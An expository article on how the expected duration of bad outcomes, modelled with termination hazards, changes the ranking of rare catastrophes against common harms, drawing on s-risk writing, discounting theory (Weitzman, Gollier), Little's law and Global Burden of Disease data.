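# How the expected duration of bad outcomes changes the ranking of rare catastrophes and common harms

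## Expected disvalue and the rate at which bad outcomes end

Expected disvalue is a measure for comparing possible harms that differ in probability, severity and duration. An outcome's disvalue is a number for how bad it is, on an additive scale, so two outcomes of disvalue 5 are together as bad as one of disvalue 10. Expected disvalue is the sum of each possible outcome's disvalue multiplied by its probability. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the same sum taken over goods and harms together is called expected utility, and the standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

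By expected disvalue, a rare catastrophe can outrank a common harm that is thousands of times more likely, if the catastrophe is severe enough and lasts long enough. Duration is easy to overlook, but it can affect the ranking as much as probability does. At the same severity, extending an outcome from ten years to ten thousand increases its expected disvalue by a factor of a thousand, as does raising its probability from one in ten thousand to one in ten.

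### Probability, severity, duration

*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021), an essay on how much extreme outcomes should count, gives the definition in its general form. Let S(ω) be the amount of suffering in a possible future ω, and let P describe how likely the possible futures are. The expected amount of suffering is then

E(S) = ∫ S(ω) dP(ω),

where the integral does the work of a sum when there are too many possible futures to list. Duration does not appear in this expression. To bring it in, take a single kind of bad outcome that begins with probability p. While it lasts it causes s units of disvalue a year; this is its severity. It lasts T years, where T is uncertain and has the average E[T]. Then

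expected disvalue = p × s × E[T].

A one-in-ten chance of an outcome with severity 3 and an expected duration of 20 years has an expected disvalue of 0.1 × 3 × 20 = 6.

Severity in this sense, s, includes the number of victims, so a harm to a million people has a larger s than the same harm to one person. Other writers treat the two separately. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk by Max Daniel, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in mapping risks by scope (how many individuals they would affect) and severity (how bad they would be for one of those individuals).

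The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that severity stays constant, so the formula doesn't apply to an outcome that spreads or that its victims get used to. The second is that disvalue is proportional to duration, so that 200 years are twice as bad as 100, which not everyone will accept. The third is that possible durations can be averaged, weighted by probability, so that a certain 50 years is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of 5,000 years and a 99% chance of nothing. This last assumption is ordinary expected utility theory, which has well-known critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists the St. Petersburg paradox among their arguments. In the paradox, a game of chance has an infinite expected payoff, so under the theory a player should pay any finite sum to play it.

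Ranking risks by expected disvalue is not enough to decide what to work on. Daniel argues that preventing the worst risks is not necessarily the best thing to do, because that also depends on how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already working on it. He therefore rejects the argument that preventing risks of vast suffering is the best thing to do simply because they are the worst risks. Expected disvalue accounts for probability but not for the other two factors.

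### A constant hazard

The remaining term, E[T], is easiest to think about using the termination hazard, or hazard for short. This is the rate per year at which a bad outcome ends, given that it has not ended yet, and it is usually written λ.

The blogger dynomight, in *Life with hazard ratios*, illustrates a constant hazard with a world where people die only by Russian roulette, which they play once a day from birth with a revolver that has 54,786 chambers and 2 bullets. The average life in days is the number of chambers divided by the number of bullets, which comes to 75 years. Removing one bullet doubles the average to 150 years, because anyone the missing bullet would have killed will probably live a long time before hitting the remaining one. The daily risk is the same at every age.

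With a constant hazard λ, the probability that an outcome is still going t years after it began is e^(−λt). Each future year adds to the expected disvalue in proportion to the chance that the outcome lasts that long, and adding up e^(−λt) over all future time gives 1/λ. The expected duration is therefore 1/λ, and the formula becomes

expected disvalue = p × s / λ.

The half-life, the time by which the outcome has an even chance of having ended, is about 0.69/λ. This is shorter than the average duration because a minority of very long runs pulls the average up.

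Take a hazard of 0.02, or roughly 2% a year. The expected duration is 50 years and the half-life about 35. Individual runs scatter widely around those figures:

| Years since the outcome began | Probability that it is still going |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 500 | about 1 in 22,000 |

So an outcome with a mean duration of 50 years may well last a century, and there is no date by which it must end. As long as λ is constant and known, an observer can't use the outcome's age to predict how much longer it will last. Someone who finds it still going after 200 years should expect it to last another 50, the same as at the start.

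Real hazards often change with age. In dynomight's contrasting case, people are safe until 75 and then play Russian roulette daily with two bullets in six chambers. Removing one bullet halves the risk but adds almost nothing to life expectancy, because the remaining bullet still kills nearly everyone soon. Actual human mortality lies between this case and a constant hazard, but closer to this case. For men in the United States, whose life expectancy is 75.8 years, dynomight estimates that a 10% lower risk of death at every age adds about 1.3 years. Under a constant hazard with the same mean, it would add more than 8. If bad outcomes become more likely to end as they age, as human lives do, a modest error about the hazard changes their expected duration only a little. Under a constant hazard, estimating λ at twice its true value halves the estimated duration, and the estimated disvalue with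 it.

### Why it matters that the total is finite

If λ is zero, the outcome never ends, so E[T] is infinite. The expected disvalue, p × s × E[T], is then also infinite for any p above zero.

Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a rational person should wager for God, has the same structure. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses, salvation has infinite utility and everything else has finite utility, so any positive probability that God exists gives the wager for God infinite expected utility. Some readers of Pascal also assign negative infinite utility to the misery of those who wager against a God who exists. In a ranking of risks, endless harm corresponds to that misery.

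A one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless harm, even a mild one, outranks the certainty of any finite catastrophe. Evidence about the probability of the endless harm can't change this ranking unless it shows that the probability is exactly zero. The encyclopedia's entry gives an example from the debate over recombinant DNA. The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised an argument, which he attributed to Mazzocchi, for banning all such research if a killer bacterium had "even the smallest possibility of occurring". Under that rule, a biologist's estimate of the odds would make no difference unless it was zero. Anthony Kenny's suggestion that nuclear Armageddon has negative infinite utility also makes the size of any nonzero probability irrelevant.

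Worse, expected disvalue cannot rank endless harms against one another. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek raised this kind of objection to Pascal's wager. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does going out for a hamburger, since there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway. Applied to harms, the objection is that every available act leaves some chance of an endless harm, so all acts have infinite expected disvalue. A policy that halves the chance of the endless harm does not reduce its expected disvalue. If there is also some chance of an endless good, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between options with infinite expectations by choosing the one whose infinite payoff is more probable.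 This is sensible, but it still ranks every endless harm above every finite harm.

Any hazard above zero removes this form of the problem, because the outcome's probability affects its ranking again. Suppose λ is one in a million per year, so the outcome lasts a million years on average. If its severity is 100 and its probability is one in a trillion, its expected disvalue is 0.0001, the same as that of a certain harm of severity 1 that lasts just under an hour.

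Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* makes the parallel point about the value of preventing extinction. In all 20 of its scenarios, the cumulative value of prevention converges to a finite number as the time horizon goes to infinity, and it concludes that even a minuscule credence in one scenario "won't overshadow the collective view". This is right about infinite values but too strong as a general claim, because a finite value can still outweigh the rest after multiplication by a small probability if it is large enough.

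Daniel, in the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, also says that worry about vast future suffering is not Pascal's wager, but for a different reason. He argues that Pascal had no defensible basis for thinking one kind of hell more probable than its rivals, while forecasts of future suffering can draw on scientific theory and knowledge about the world. That is a fair defence of the probabilities, but good evidence about p affects the expected disvalue only because the suffering has a finite duration. If it were literally endless, a well-founded 1% and an arbitrary one in a trillion would give the same infinite product.

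### Where the question comes up

Three bodies of writing run into the arithmetic of p × s / λ, mostly without using those symbols.

S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering in amounts that are significant on a cosmic scale. Later authors take this term's definition from Althaus and Gloor's article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. The article observes that work against extinction makes it likelier that there will be a future but often does little to change how much suffering that future contains. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni describes persistent states, which the world would not leave for a very long time, if ever. For the reasons given above, the expected disvalue of a state that lasts a very long time is very different from that of one that never ends. DiGiovanni also grants that the case for concentrating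 on the worst outcomes holds only if they are probable enough to matter in practice, a condition that is meaningful only if the stakes are finite. Daniel gives a toy example in which only duration changes. If a superintelligent AI were certain to shut down after 1,000 years, the risk of human extinction would be much as before, but suffering that would otherwise have continued past that point would stop.

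Writers on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, ask how the expected duration of good outcomes affects their value. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) quotes Nick Beckstead's premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, from which he infers that the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Sittler's *The expected value of the long-term future* uses a simple mathematical model to identify the empirical assumptions behind such arguments. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines how the expected value of the future depends on the hazard, here the risk of extinction. Its basic model, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper traces to Toby Ord and to Adamczewski, gives each century of human existence a constant value v and a constant risk r of extinction,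 after which there is no further value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. A risk of 20% a century makes the whole future worth only four centuries like the present one, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand. This is s/λ with the sign reversed, except that time is counted in centuries. Because extinction cuts off a stream of value in his model, Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely have less future value to protect. If the stream is one of disvalue, a high hazard reduces the expected disvalue.

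Economists use the same expression for discounting. If there is a chance λ each year that nobody will be left to enjoy a benefit, a benefit t years away shrinks by the factor e^(−λt), just as it would under a discount rate of λ. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares Stern's figure for extinction risk, 0.1% a year, with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. If these rates stay constant, Stern's implies a mean time to extinction of 1,000 years and Ng's implies 10,000 or more, so a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points changes the expected length of the future at least tenfold. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), extinction risk raises the discount rate directly, so the greater the danger, the less a society values long-term investments, including those that would reduce the danger.

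### A common harm and a rare catastrophe

This example compares two hypothetical harms. The numbers are chosen for easy multiplication and are not estimates of actual risks. The common harm has a probability of 0.2, a severity of 1 and a mean duration of 10 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.1 a year. The rare catastrophe has a probability of 0.0001, a severity of 100 and an unspecified duration.

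The catastrophe is 2,000 times less likely than the common harm and 100 times as severe, so it ranks lower on probability and severity alone. It can rank higher only if it lasts long enough. The first step is therefore to find how long the catastrophe must last, on average, for its expected disvalue to exceed that of the common harm, and how low its hazard (the rate at which it ends) must be for it to last that long.

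The other question arises because the value of λ is uncertain. Someone may think the catastrophe would very likely end at a rate of about 2% a year, but can't rule out a low-hazard case in which the rate is far lower. This case is improbable, but its expected duration is enormous. Should it get extra weight for that reason, or does the ordinary average over the possible hazards already weight it correctly?

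## Comparing a rare catastrophe with a common harm when the hazard is known

When both hazards are known, ranking the two harms only takes the formula p × s / λ, worked out once for each. The catastrophe ranks higher only if

(p × s / λ for the catastrophe) > (p × s / λ for the common harm).

In the running example, the common harm has an expected disvalue of 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 2. For the catastrophe, probability times severity is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. Each year of expected duration therefore adds 0.01 to its expected disvalue, and it needs 200 such years to reach 2. This is the break-even duration, the expected duration at which the two harms have equal expected disvalue. It corresponds to a hazard of 0.005, or about a half-percent chance of ending each year. In general,

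break-even duration = (expected disvalue of the common harm) / (p × s for the catastrophe).

| Catastrophe's hazard per year | Expected duration in years | Expected disvalue | Relative to the common harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | one-twentieth |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.5 | one-quarter |
| 0.005 | 200 | 2 | equal |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 times |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 times |

The rows differ only in the hazard. The catastrophe's expected disvalue is 200 times higher at a hazard of 0.0001 than at 0.02. People living through its first decade would still learn little about which hazard applied, because the catastrophe has a 99.9% chance of lasting ten years at the lower hazard and an 82% chance at the higher one.

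An error in any of the other inputs changes the break-even duration by the same factor. If the catastrophe is half as likely as estimated, it has to last 400 years on average instead of 200. If it is ten times as severe, 20 years is enough. We can also use the formula to find the break-even probability for a given duration. If the hazard is 0.02, the catastrophe lasts 50 years on average, and its probability would have to be 0.0004, four times the figure in the example, for its expected harm to equal that of the common harm.

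The rule depends only on the expected duration, so it doesn't require a constant hazard. If the hazard changes with age, the expected duration replaces 1/λ.

Epidemiologists use the same product without the severity term. In lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, the mean time people spend ill equals the risk of ever falling ill multiplied by the mean duration of illness in those who do. By that measure, the expected duration of the common harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 years, and that of the catastrophe at break-even is 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02 years, or about a week. The two have the same expected disvalue because the catastrophe has a severity of 100 and the common harm has a severity of 1.

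### A ceiling on the catastrophe's disvalue

Suppose that no bad outcome can have a hazard below some minimum. No expected duration can then exceed 1 divided by that minimum, so

expected disvalue ≤ p × s / (minimum hazard).

With severity 100 and a minimum hazard of 0.0001, this ceiling is 1,000,000 × p, which is 100 for the catastrophe in the example, where p = 0.0001. If its probability were below two in a million, the ceiling would be below 2 and the common harm would rank higher whatever the catastrophe's actual hazard. A higher minimum hazard excludes more catastrophes. If the minimum were 0.02, every catastrophe of severity 100 with a probability below 0.0004 would rank below the common harm, including the one in the example.

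The ceiling is a stronger result than finiteness, which doesn't guarantee that very improbable catastrophes rank below common harms. For example, a catastrophe with a probability of one in a trillion and a severity of 100 still ranks above the common harm if its hazard is below 5 in 100 billion per year, which means an expected duration of more than 20 billion years. Unless the same minimum hazard applies to all catastrophes, a low enough hazard can make up for any probability, however small. Severity needs a limit for the same reason, because a high enough severity could otherwise offset any reduction in probability.

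The ceiling also applies when the hazard is unknown. Someone who doesn't know whether the catastrophe's hazard is 0.02 or 0.0001, but is sure it is at least 0.0001, can conclude that the catastrophe's expected disvalue is at most 100, because an average over possible hazards can't exceed the largest value being averaged. They need a reason to believe in that minimum, or in some other limit on expected duration, such as a background hazard or a fixed horizon.

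### When one hazard ends both harms

Sometimes the same event would end both harms. For example, both might depend on one government's policies and stop when that government fell. The two harms then have the same hazard, λ, which cancels from the comparison, so the catastrophe ranks higher only if its p × s is larger. In the example, p × s is 0.01 for the catastrophe and 0.2 for the common harm, so the common harm is 20 times worse at every λ. If the government's hazard is 0.1, the expected disvalue is 2 for the common harm and 0.1 for the catastrophe. If the hazard is 0.0001, these rise to 2,000 and 100.

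The lower hazard makes both harms a thousand times worse, which may be a good reason to spend more on preventing either of them, but it gives no reason to switch from one to the other. The catastrophe ranks above the common harm only if its hazard is less than one-twentieth of the common harm's. Since the common harm's hazard is 0.1, the break-even hazard for the catastrophe is 0.1 / 20 = 0.005.

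An argument that a catastrophe would last for thousands of years is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how long the common harm would last. Whatever would make the catastrophe last may also make the common harm last. If future societies are likely to be so stable that nobody can reform them, that stability would preserve their ordinary injustices as well as their atrocities. Ranking the catastrophe first because it would last longer requires something that would end the common harm but not the catastrophe, such as a cure for the common harm alone. If the same event could end both harms, but each could also end in other ways, the shared event brings their expected durations closer together.

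### Common harms that recur

The comparison so far has covered only common harms that happen at most once, but many, such as colds and floods, recur. The total harm they do depends on how often episodes begin and how long each one lasts, and a theorem from queueing theory connects the two.

Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, showed that the average number of units in a queuing system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each spends there. The result is now known as Little's law. Its usual form is L = λW, where λ is the arrival rate. Since λ here is the termination hazard, write a for the number of episodes that begin each year. Then

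average number of episodes under way = a × E[T].

The University of Nottingham's *Relationship between incidence and prevalence* applies this to colds. A group of 50 people catches 75 colds a year, one or two each, and a cold lasts a week on average. The average number of people with a cold at any given moment is therefore 75 × 7/365, or about 1.4.

The proof uses a plot of the number of episodes under way against time. Each episode adds a strip one unit high and as long as the episode lasts, so the area under the plot is the total duration of all the episodes. Dividing this area by the length of the period gives the average number under way, and dividing it by the number of episodes gives their average duration. The average number under way therefore equals the average duration multiplied by the number of episodes per year. Episodes that start before the period or end after it introduce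 a small error, which shrinks to nothing relative to the total as the period gets longer.

Little assumed that the averages are finite and that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time. He also assumed a technical property of arrivals that ensures one long history shows the same average rate as the full range of possible histories. Under these assumptions, durations can follow any distribution with a finite mean, so episodes need not have a constant hazard. One arrival can also make the next more or less likely.

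He also dealt with arrivals that never join the queue. The formula works if *a* and the average time both exclude them, or if both include them with a time of zero. It fails if *a* includes them but the average time doesn't. The same choice applies to dangers that only sometimes cause harm. If one flood warning in five leads to a flood, one can count only the floods, or count every warning and give the false alarms a duration of zero. Both methods give the same average number of floods under way.

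Multiplying both sides of the law by severity shows that a recurring harm causes an average of s × a × E[T] units of disvalue a year. Suppose the common harm in the example recurs about once every 50 years, instead of having a single 0.2 chance of happening. Each episode still has a severity of 1 and lasts ten years on average. The average number of episodes under way is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the average disvalue is 0.2 units a year.

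How long episodes keep recurring depends on a different hazard from the one that ends each episode. Suppose the hazard of new episodes stopping for good is 0.001 a year, perhaps because someone finds a way to prevent them. Episodes then recur for 1,000 years on average, and about 20 occur, with a total disvalue of 200. To match this, the catastrophe would need an expected duration of 20,000 years instead of 200. Anyone who used the hazard of a single episode, 0.1, would count only the first episode and put the total at 10.

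A series of short episodes can be treated as one long harm. Its severity is s × a × E[T], and its hazard is the rate at which the series stops. If whatever stops the series would also end the catastrophe, that rate cancels as before. This again leaves 0.2 against 0.01, so the common harm is 20 times worse whatever the shared hazard is. Lasting for millennia therefore does not raise a catastrophe's ranking against a minor harm that keeps returning for as long.

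Once it has begun, a 200-year catastrophe of severity 100 causes 20,000 units of disvalue. One episode of the common harm causes 10, so the catastrophe is as bad as 2,000 episodes, or 100,000 if it lasts 10,000 years. If disvalue is additive, it makes no difference whether the episodes happen one after another or in different towns at once. In the original example, the common harm is also 2,000 times as likely as the catastrophe (0.2 compared with 0.0001), so the two have equal expected disvalue when the catastrophe lasts 200 years.

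The two probabilities must refer to the same period. Comparing a yearly chance of the common harm with a chance per century of the catastrophe would understate the common harm by a factor of up to 100. If 0.2 and 0.0001 are both chances per decade, and both dangers persist for the same number of decades, both totals grow by the same factor and the break-even duration stays at 200 years. Catastrophes can also recur if averting one leaves the danger in place, so recurrence favours the common harm only when the harm recurs more than the catastrophe does.

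### Mild and severe conditions in the Global Burden of Disease

The Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD), an international project that estimates how much health people lose to different causes, makes this kind of comparison with real data. Its latest round, GBD 2023, covers 375 diseases and injuries. It measures the loss in disability-adjusted life-years, each equal to one lost year of healthy life. The total is the sum of years of life lost to early death and years lived with disability.

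*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) calculates years lived with disability by multiplying the prevalence of each consequence of a disease (the number or share of people who have it) by a disability weight. The weight measures severity from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss equivalent to being dead. The paper then adjusts the results for people who have several conditions at once. It uses prevalence rather than incidence (the number of new cases) times duration, except for some injuries, where it uses durations. By Little's law, the two methods agree when case numbers are steady.

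Tension-type headache is a good example of a frequent, mild condition. By definition, an attack lasts between 30 minutes and seven days. *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Headache Collaborators, 2025) puts its prevalence at 24.9% of the world's population and its disability weight at 0.037. Since people with the condition are free of headaches most of the time, the study also estimated the share of the year they spend in pain. It used surveys of 41,653 adults in 18 countries, who reported how many days they had headaches and how many hours an episode usually lasted. Prevalence counts the people affected, while multiplying frequency by duration, as in Little's law, gives each person's time in pain. For tension-type headache, that time averaged between 1% and 5% of the year, depending on age, sex and how clearly the symptoms fitted the diagnosis.

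Schizophrenia is an example of a rare and severe condition. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates that 26.9 million people had it in 2023, or about 312 in every 100,000. The table compares both conditions with migraine and anorexia nervosa. The rates are for 2023, adjusted to a standard age structure, and the middle column is the last column divided by the first.

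| Condition | People affected per 100,000 | Healthy years lost per affected person each year | Healthy years lost per 100,000 people each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension-type headache | 24,900 | 0.0022 | 54.4 |
| Migraine | 14,100 | 0.035 | 487.5 |
| Schizophrenia | 312 | 0.63 | 197.4 |
| Anorexia nervosa | 50 | 0.22 | 10.8 |

Schizophrenia is about 80 times rarer than tension-type headache but causes 3.6 times as much loss of health. The uncertainty ranges, 145 to 250 years for schizophrenia and 37 to 77 for tension-type headache, don't overlap. The Headache Collaborators assign to tension-type headache part of the burden of medication-overuse headache, which people develop by taking painkillers too often. Tension-type headache alone accounts for roughly 23 of the resulting 54.4 years of lost health, so the gap would be wider without medication-overuse headache.

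This ranking depends on duration as well as severity. If everyone who gets tension-type headaches had one all year, the loss would be 24,900 × 0.037, or about 920 years per 100,000 people, more than four times the figure for schizophrenia. Tension-type headaches rank lower because episodes take up so little of the year, while people with schizophrenia have some disability even between acute phases.

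A case of anorexia nervosa causes about 100 times as much health loss per year as a case of tension-type headache, but anorexia is about 500 times rarer, so its total health loss is about one-fifth as large. Migraine, which is both common and severe while it lasts (its disability weight is 0.441), ranks highest in the table.

No disability weight exceeds 1, so no state of health can count as more than 27 times as bad as a tension-type headache of the same length. The catastrophe in the running example can have a severity of 100 because its severity includes the number of victims. If some suffering is worse than being dead, the disability weights understate the worst conditions.

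Prevalence is a poor basis for ranking harms that are growing or have not yet begun. The schizophrenia figures from GBD 2021, the previous round, show how growth distorts the relation between prevalence and incidence. Zhan, Wang and Shen (2025), in *Results of the Global Burden of Disease study for schizophrenia*, reported 23.18 million people with the illness in 2021 and 1.223 million new cases that year. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average duration of 19 years. The same calculation for 1990 gives about 15. Both seem short for an illness that, according to the Mental Disorder Collaborators, has little or no remission. Part of the reason is that the number of new cases each year has grown. Many patients fell ill when that number was lower, so dividing by the latest number understates how long the illness lasts.

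A catastrophe that has not happened has a prevalence of zero. Even after it began, a yearly count of existing harm would include very little of it. If the catastrophe in the running example started this year with an expected duration of 10,000 years, it would add at most 100 of its expected million units of disvalue to this year's total. The GBD counts deaths differently. It multiplies the number of people who die in a year by the years of life they could still have expected, so a death 30 years too early adds all 30 lost years to the year in which it happens. Expected disvalue does the same for every bad outcome by counting its whole expected duration from the start.

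## Why low-hazard cases dominate when the hazard is uncertain

Counting a catastrophe's whole expected duration from the start requires an estimate of its hazard, but the evidence for that estimate is bound to be poor if the catastrophe has never happened. Suppose that if the catastrophe in the running example begins, there is a 90% chance that its hazard is 0.02 a year and a 10% chance that it is 0.0001 a year. In either case, the hazard stays constant while the catastrophe lasts. The probability that the catastrophe begins is still 0.0001, and its severity is still 100.

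If we average the two hazards, we get 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.01801. Putting this average into the formula gives a duration of about 56 years and an expected disvalue of 0.56, so the common harm, at 2, would rank well above the catastrophe.

This calculation is wrong. The catastrophe lasts 50 years on average at the higher hazard and 10,000 at the lower one, so

expected duration = 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 45 + 1,000 = 1,045 years.

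Its expected disvalue is therefore 10.45, more than five times that of the common harm, so the ranking reverses. Counting cases gives the same mean duration. Of 1,000 such catastrophes, about 900 would last 50 years on average, or 45,000 years in total. The other 100 would last 10,000 years on average, or a million years in total. Together they would last 1,045,000 years, an average of 1,045 years per catastrophe.

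The formula for expected disvalue contains 1/λ, so the quantity to average is 1/λ. Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, gives the direction of the error from averaging λ instead. If a function's graph curves upward, as that of 1/λ does, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. So

E[1/λ] ≥ 1/E[λ],

and the two sides are equal only if λ is certain. Averaging the hazards therefore always understates the expected duration when there is any uncertainty about them. The single hazard that would give the right answer here is 1/1,045, or about 0.00096, which is 19 times lower than the average hazard.

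The low-hazard case has a 10% probability but contributes 1,000 of the 1,045 years, or 96% of the expected duration. The result therefore depends very little on the hazard that probably applies. Doubling that hazard from 0.02 to 0.04 shortens the expected duration by about 2%, while halving the low hazard from 0.0001 to 0.00005 almost doubles it. The probability of the low-hazard case matters just as much. Raising it from 1% to 2% increases the catastrophe's expected disvalue from 1.5 to 2.5, which is enough to rank it above the common harm, and few people could say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth.

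### Weitzman's lowest discount rate

Economists face the same averaging problem when they choose discount rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked which rate to use for the effects of climate change or nuclear waste centuries from now, when nobody knows what return capital will earn. He argued for averaging the discount factors instead of the rates, where the factor for a rate of r and a delay of t years is e^(−rt).

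In the simplest version of his argument, scenario j has probability p_j and a constant discount rate r_j. The average discount factor at time t is

A(t) = Σ p_j e^(−r_j t).

The effective discount rate, R(t), is the proportional rate at which A(t) is shrinking at time t. Differentiating A(t) shows that R(t) is a weighted average of the possible rates, in which scenario j has the weight

w_j(t) = p_j e^(−r_j t) / A(t).

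The weights start equal to the probabilities and shift over time towards scenarios with low rates. If scenario 1 has the lowest rate, the weight of any other scenario relative to it is (p_j / p_1) e^(−(r_j − r_1)t), which shrinks to zero as t grows. The weight on the lowest rate therefore approaches 1, however improbable that rate was at the start. Weitzman also showed that the effective rate falls continuously, at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates.

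When the theorem is applied to hazards instead of discount rates, the catastrophe's effective hazard starts at 0.018 and falls towards 0.0001, coming within 10% of that limit after 500 years. The theorem does not justify using the lowest hazard from the beginning, which would give an expected duration of 10,000 years and an expected disvalue of 100, nearly ten times too high. The lowest hazard determines how fast the late years lose weight relative to one another, but the weight of each must still be multiplied by the 10% probability that this hazard is the true one. After 1,000 years the catastrophe has a 9% chance of still going, compared with 90% if the low hazard were certain.

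The argument also comes up in debates about how long humanity will last. *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post on longtermism, assumes an elevated risk of catastrophe for the next two centuries and a fixed risk of 1 in 10,000 a year after that, which gives another 8,200 years of expected human existence. A reply objects that civilisation may well reach a state in which the risk is close to zero. Citing Weitzman, it adds that the possibilities with high rates eventually contribute almost nothing to the estimate, whereas doubt about whether the rate is low reduces it only by a constant factor. The reply is right about the arithmetic, since a 10% chance that the long-run risk is one in a million a year would by itself contribute about 100,000 years. Anyone who settles on 8,200 therefore has to be almost certain that civilisation can't reach such a state.

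The post concedes that its rate of 1 in 10,000 could be far too high or far too low, and these errors don't cancel out. If the true rate were equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower, the expected duration would be 50,500 years instead of 10,000.

### Gollier's objection

Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same uncertainty about rates leads to the opposite of Weitzman's conclusion if one compares costs and benefits at the later date instead of today. In *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?* (2009), he credits Pazner and Razin with the original observation.

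Suppose a project will pay 1,000 euros in 100 years, and capital will earn either 1% or 5% a year, with equal chances. The investor will learn which rate applies once the project starts. On Weitzman's approach, the investor then sells the future payment on the credit market. The payment sells for 368 euros at 1% and 7 euros at 5%, an average of 187, so the project is worth doing if it costs less than 187 euros. On Gollier's approach, the investor borrows the cost and repays the debt out of the 1,000 euros. Each euro of debt grows to 2.7 euros at 1% and 148 euros at 5%, an average of about 76, so the payment covers the average debt only if the project costs less than 13 euros. The effective discount rate is 1.7% on Weitzman's approach and 4.3% on Gollier's. Over longer periods, Weitzman's rate tends to the lowest possible rate and Gollier's to the highest.

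Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both calculations leave out how much an extra euro is worth to people in each scenario. In the joint model, people adjust their saving once they know the rate, until a euro today is worth as much to them as what it would grow into by any later date. If we weight each scenario's probability by the value of an extra euro in that scenario, the two calculations agree. The resulting discount rate falls over time towards the lowest possible rate, as Weitzman had said.

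According to Gollier's paper, Weitzman's original formula is exact only for people with logarithmic utility, and it gives too high a rate for people who are more risk-averse. The decline in the discount rate also depends on shocks to the return on capital being persistent. If one year's return carries no information about the next year's, the rate should be the same at every horizon.

The dispute is about rates of return, and it doesn't affect the figure of 1,045 years. An investor can move money between dates by borrowing and lending, so the date at which one takes the average matters, but nobody can move years of catastrophe between dates this way. If the hazard is λ, the probability that the outcome lasts beyond t years is e^(−λt). Probability theory allows only one way to combine the possible hazards, which is to multiply the probability of each hazard by the probability of lasting beyond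 t years under it, and add the products. Gollier's method would instead average e^(λt), the reciprocal of the probability of lasting beyond t years, which is greater than 1 and so can't be a probability.

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) considers a future reward that might be lost before it arrives, when the hazard of losing it is uncertain. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* restates Sozou's rule, which is to average the survival curves for the possible hazards, weighting each curve by the probability that its hazard is the true one. For one particular spread of hazards, the averaged curve is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. This hyperbola falls so slowly that the expected duration it implies is infinite.

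### How long a low hazard has to stay low

Gollier's condition about persistence carries over to hazards. The two-rate version assumes that the catastrophe keeps the hazard it starts with. Suppose instead that the hazard changes from time to time, and each new value has a 90% chance of being 0.02 and a 10% chance of being 0.0001, whatever the previous value was. The catastrophe continues through these changes.

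If the hazard changes at a rate of c per year, let M be the expected time until either a change or the end of the catastrophe:

M = 0.9 / (0.02 + c) + 0.1 / (0.0001 + c).

Let D be the expected duration. The chance that the change comes first is c × M, and in that case the expected remaining duration is D again. Therefore D = M + cMD, so D = M / (1 − cM).

| Average time between changes of hazard | Expected duration in years | Expected disvalue |
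|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56 | 0.56 |
| 100 years | 66 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 years | 154 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 years | 576 | 5.76 |
| It never changes | 1,045 | 10.45 |

So the expected duration of 56 years, calculated from the average hazard, is correct for a catastrophe whose hazard changes about once a year. Even if the hazard typically stays the same for a century, the expected duration rises by only ten years. The catastrophe ranks above the common harm only if the hazard changes less often than about once in 1,500 years.

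Weitzman made a related point about interest rates that drift back towards a normal level. He wrote that if they do so very slowly, his result holds for the "far-distant" centuries but fails for the "far-far-distant" millennia. Similarly, for low-hazard cases to dominate, the circumstances that prevent a catastrophe from ending must be likely to last for many centuries. A dictatorship whose opponents are all in prison has a low hazard this year, but the hazard could rise if its next ruler releases them.

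### Persistence as evidence

An expected duration already gives low-hazard cases more weight, because bad outcomes last longer in them. The low-hazard case enters the average at 10,000 years and the other case at 50, so each percentage point of probability on the low-hazard case adds 200 times as much to the expected total. People who say that low-hazard cases deserve extra weight may just mean this, but any weight beyond it needs a separate reason.

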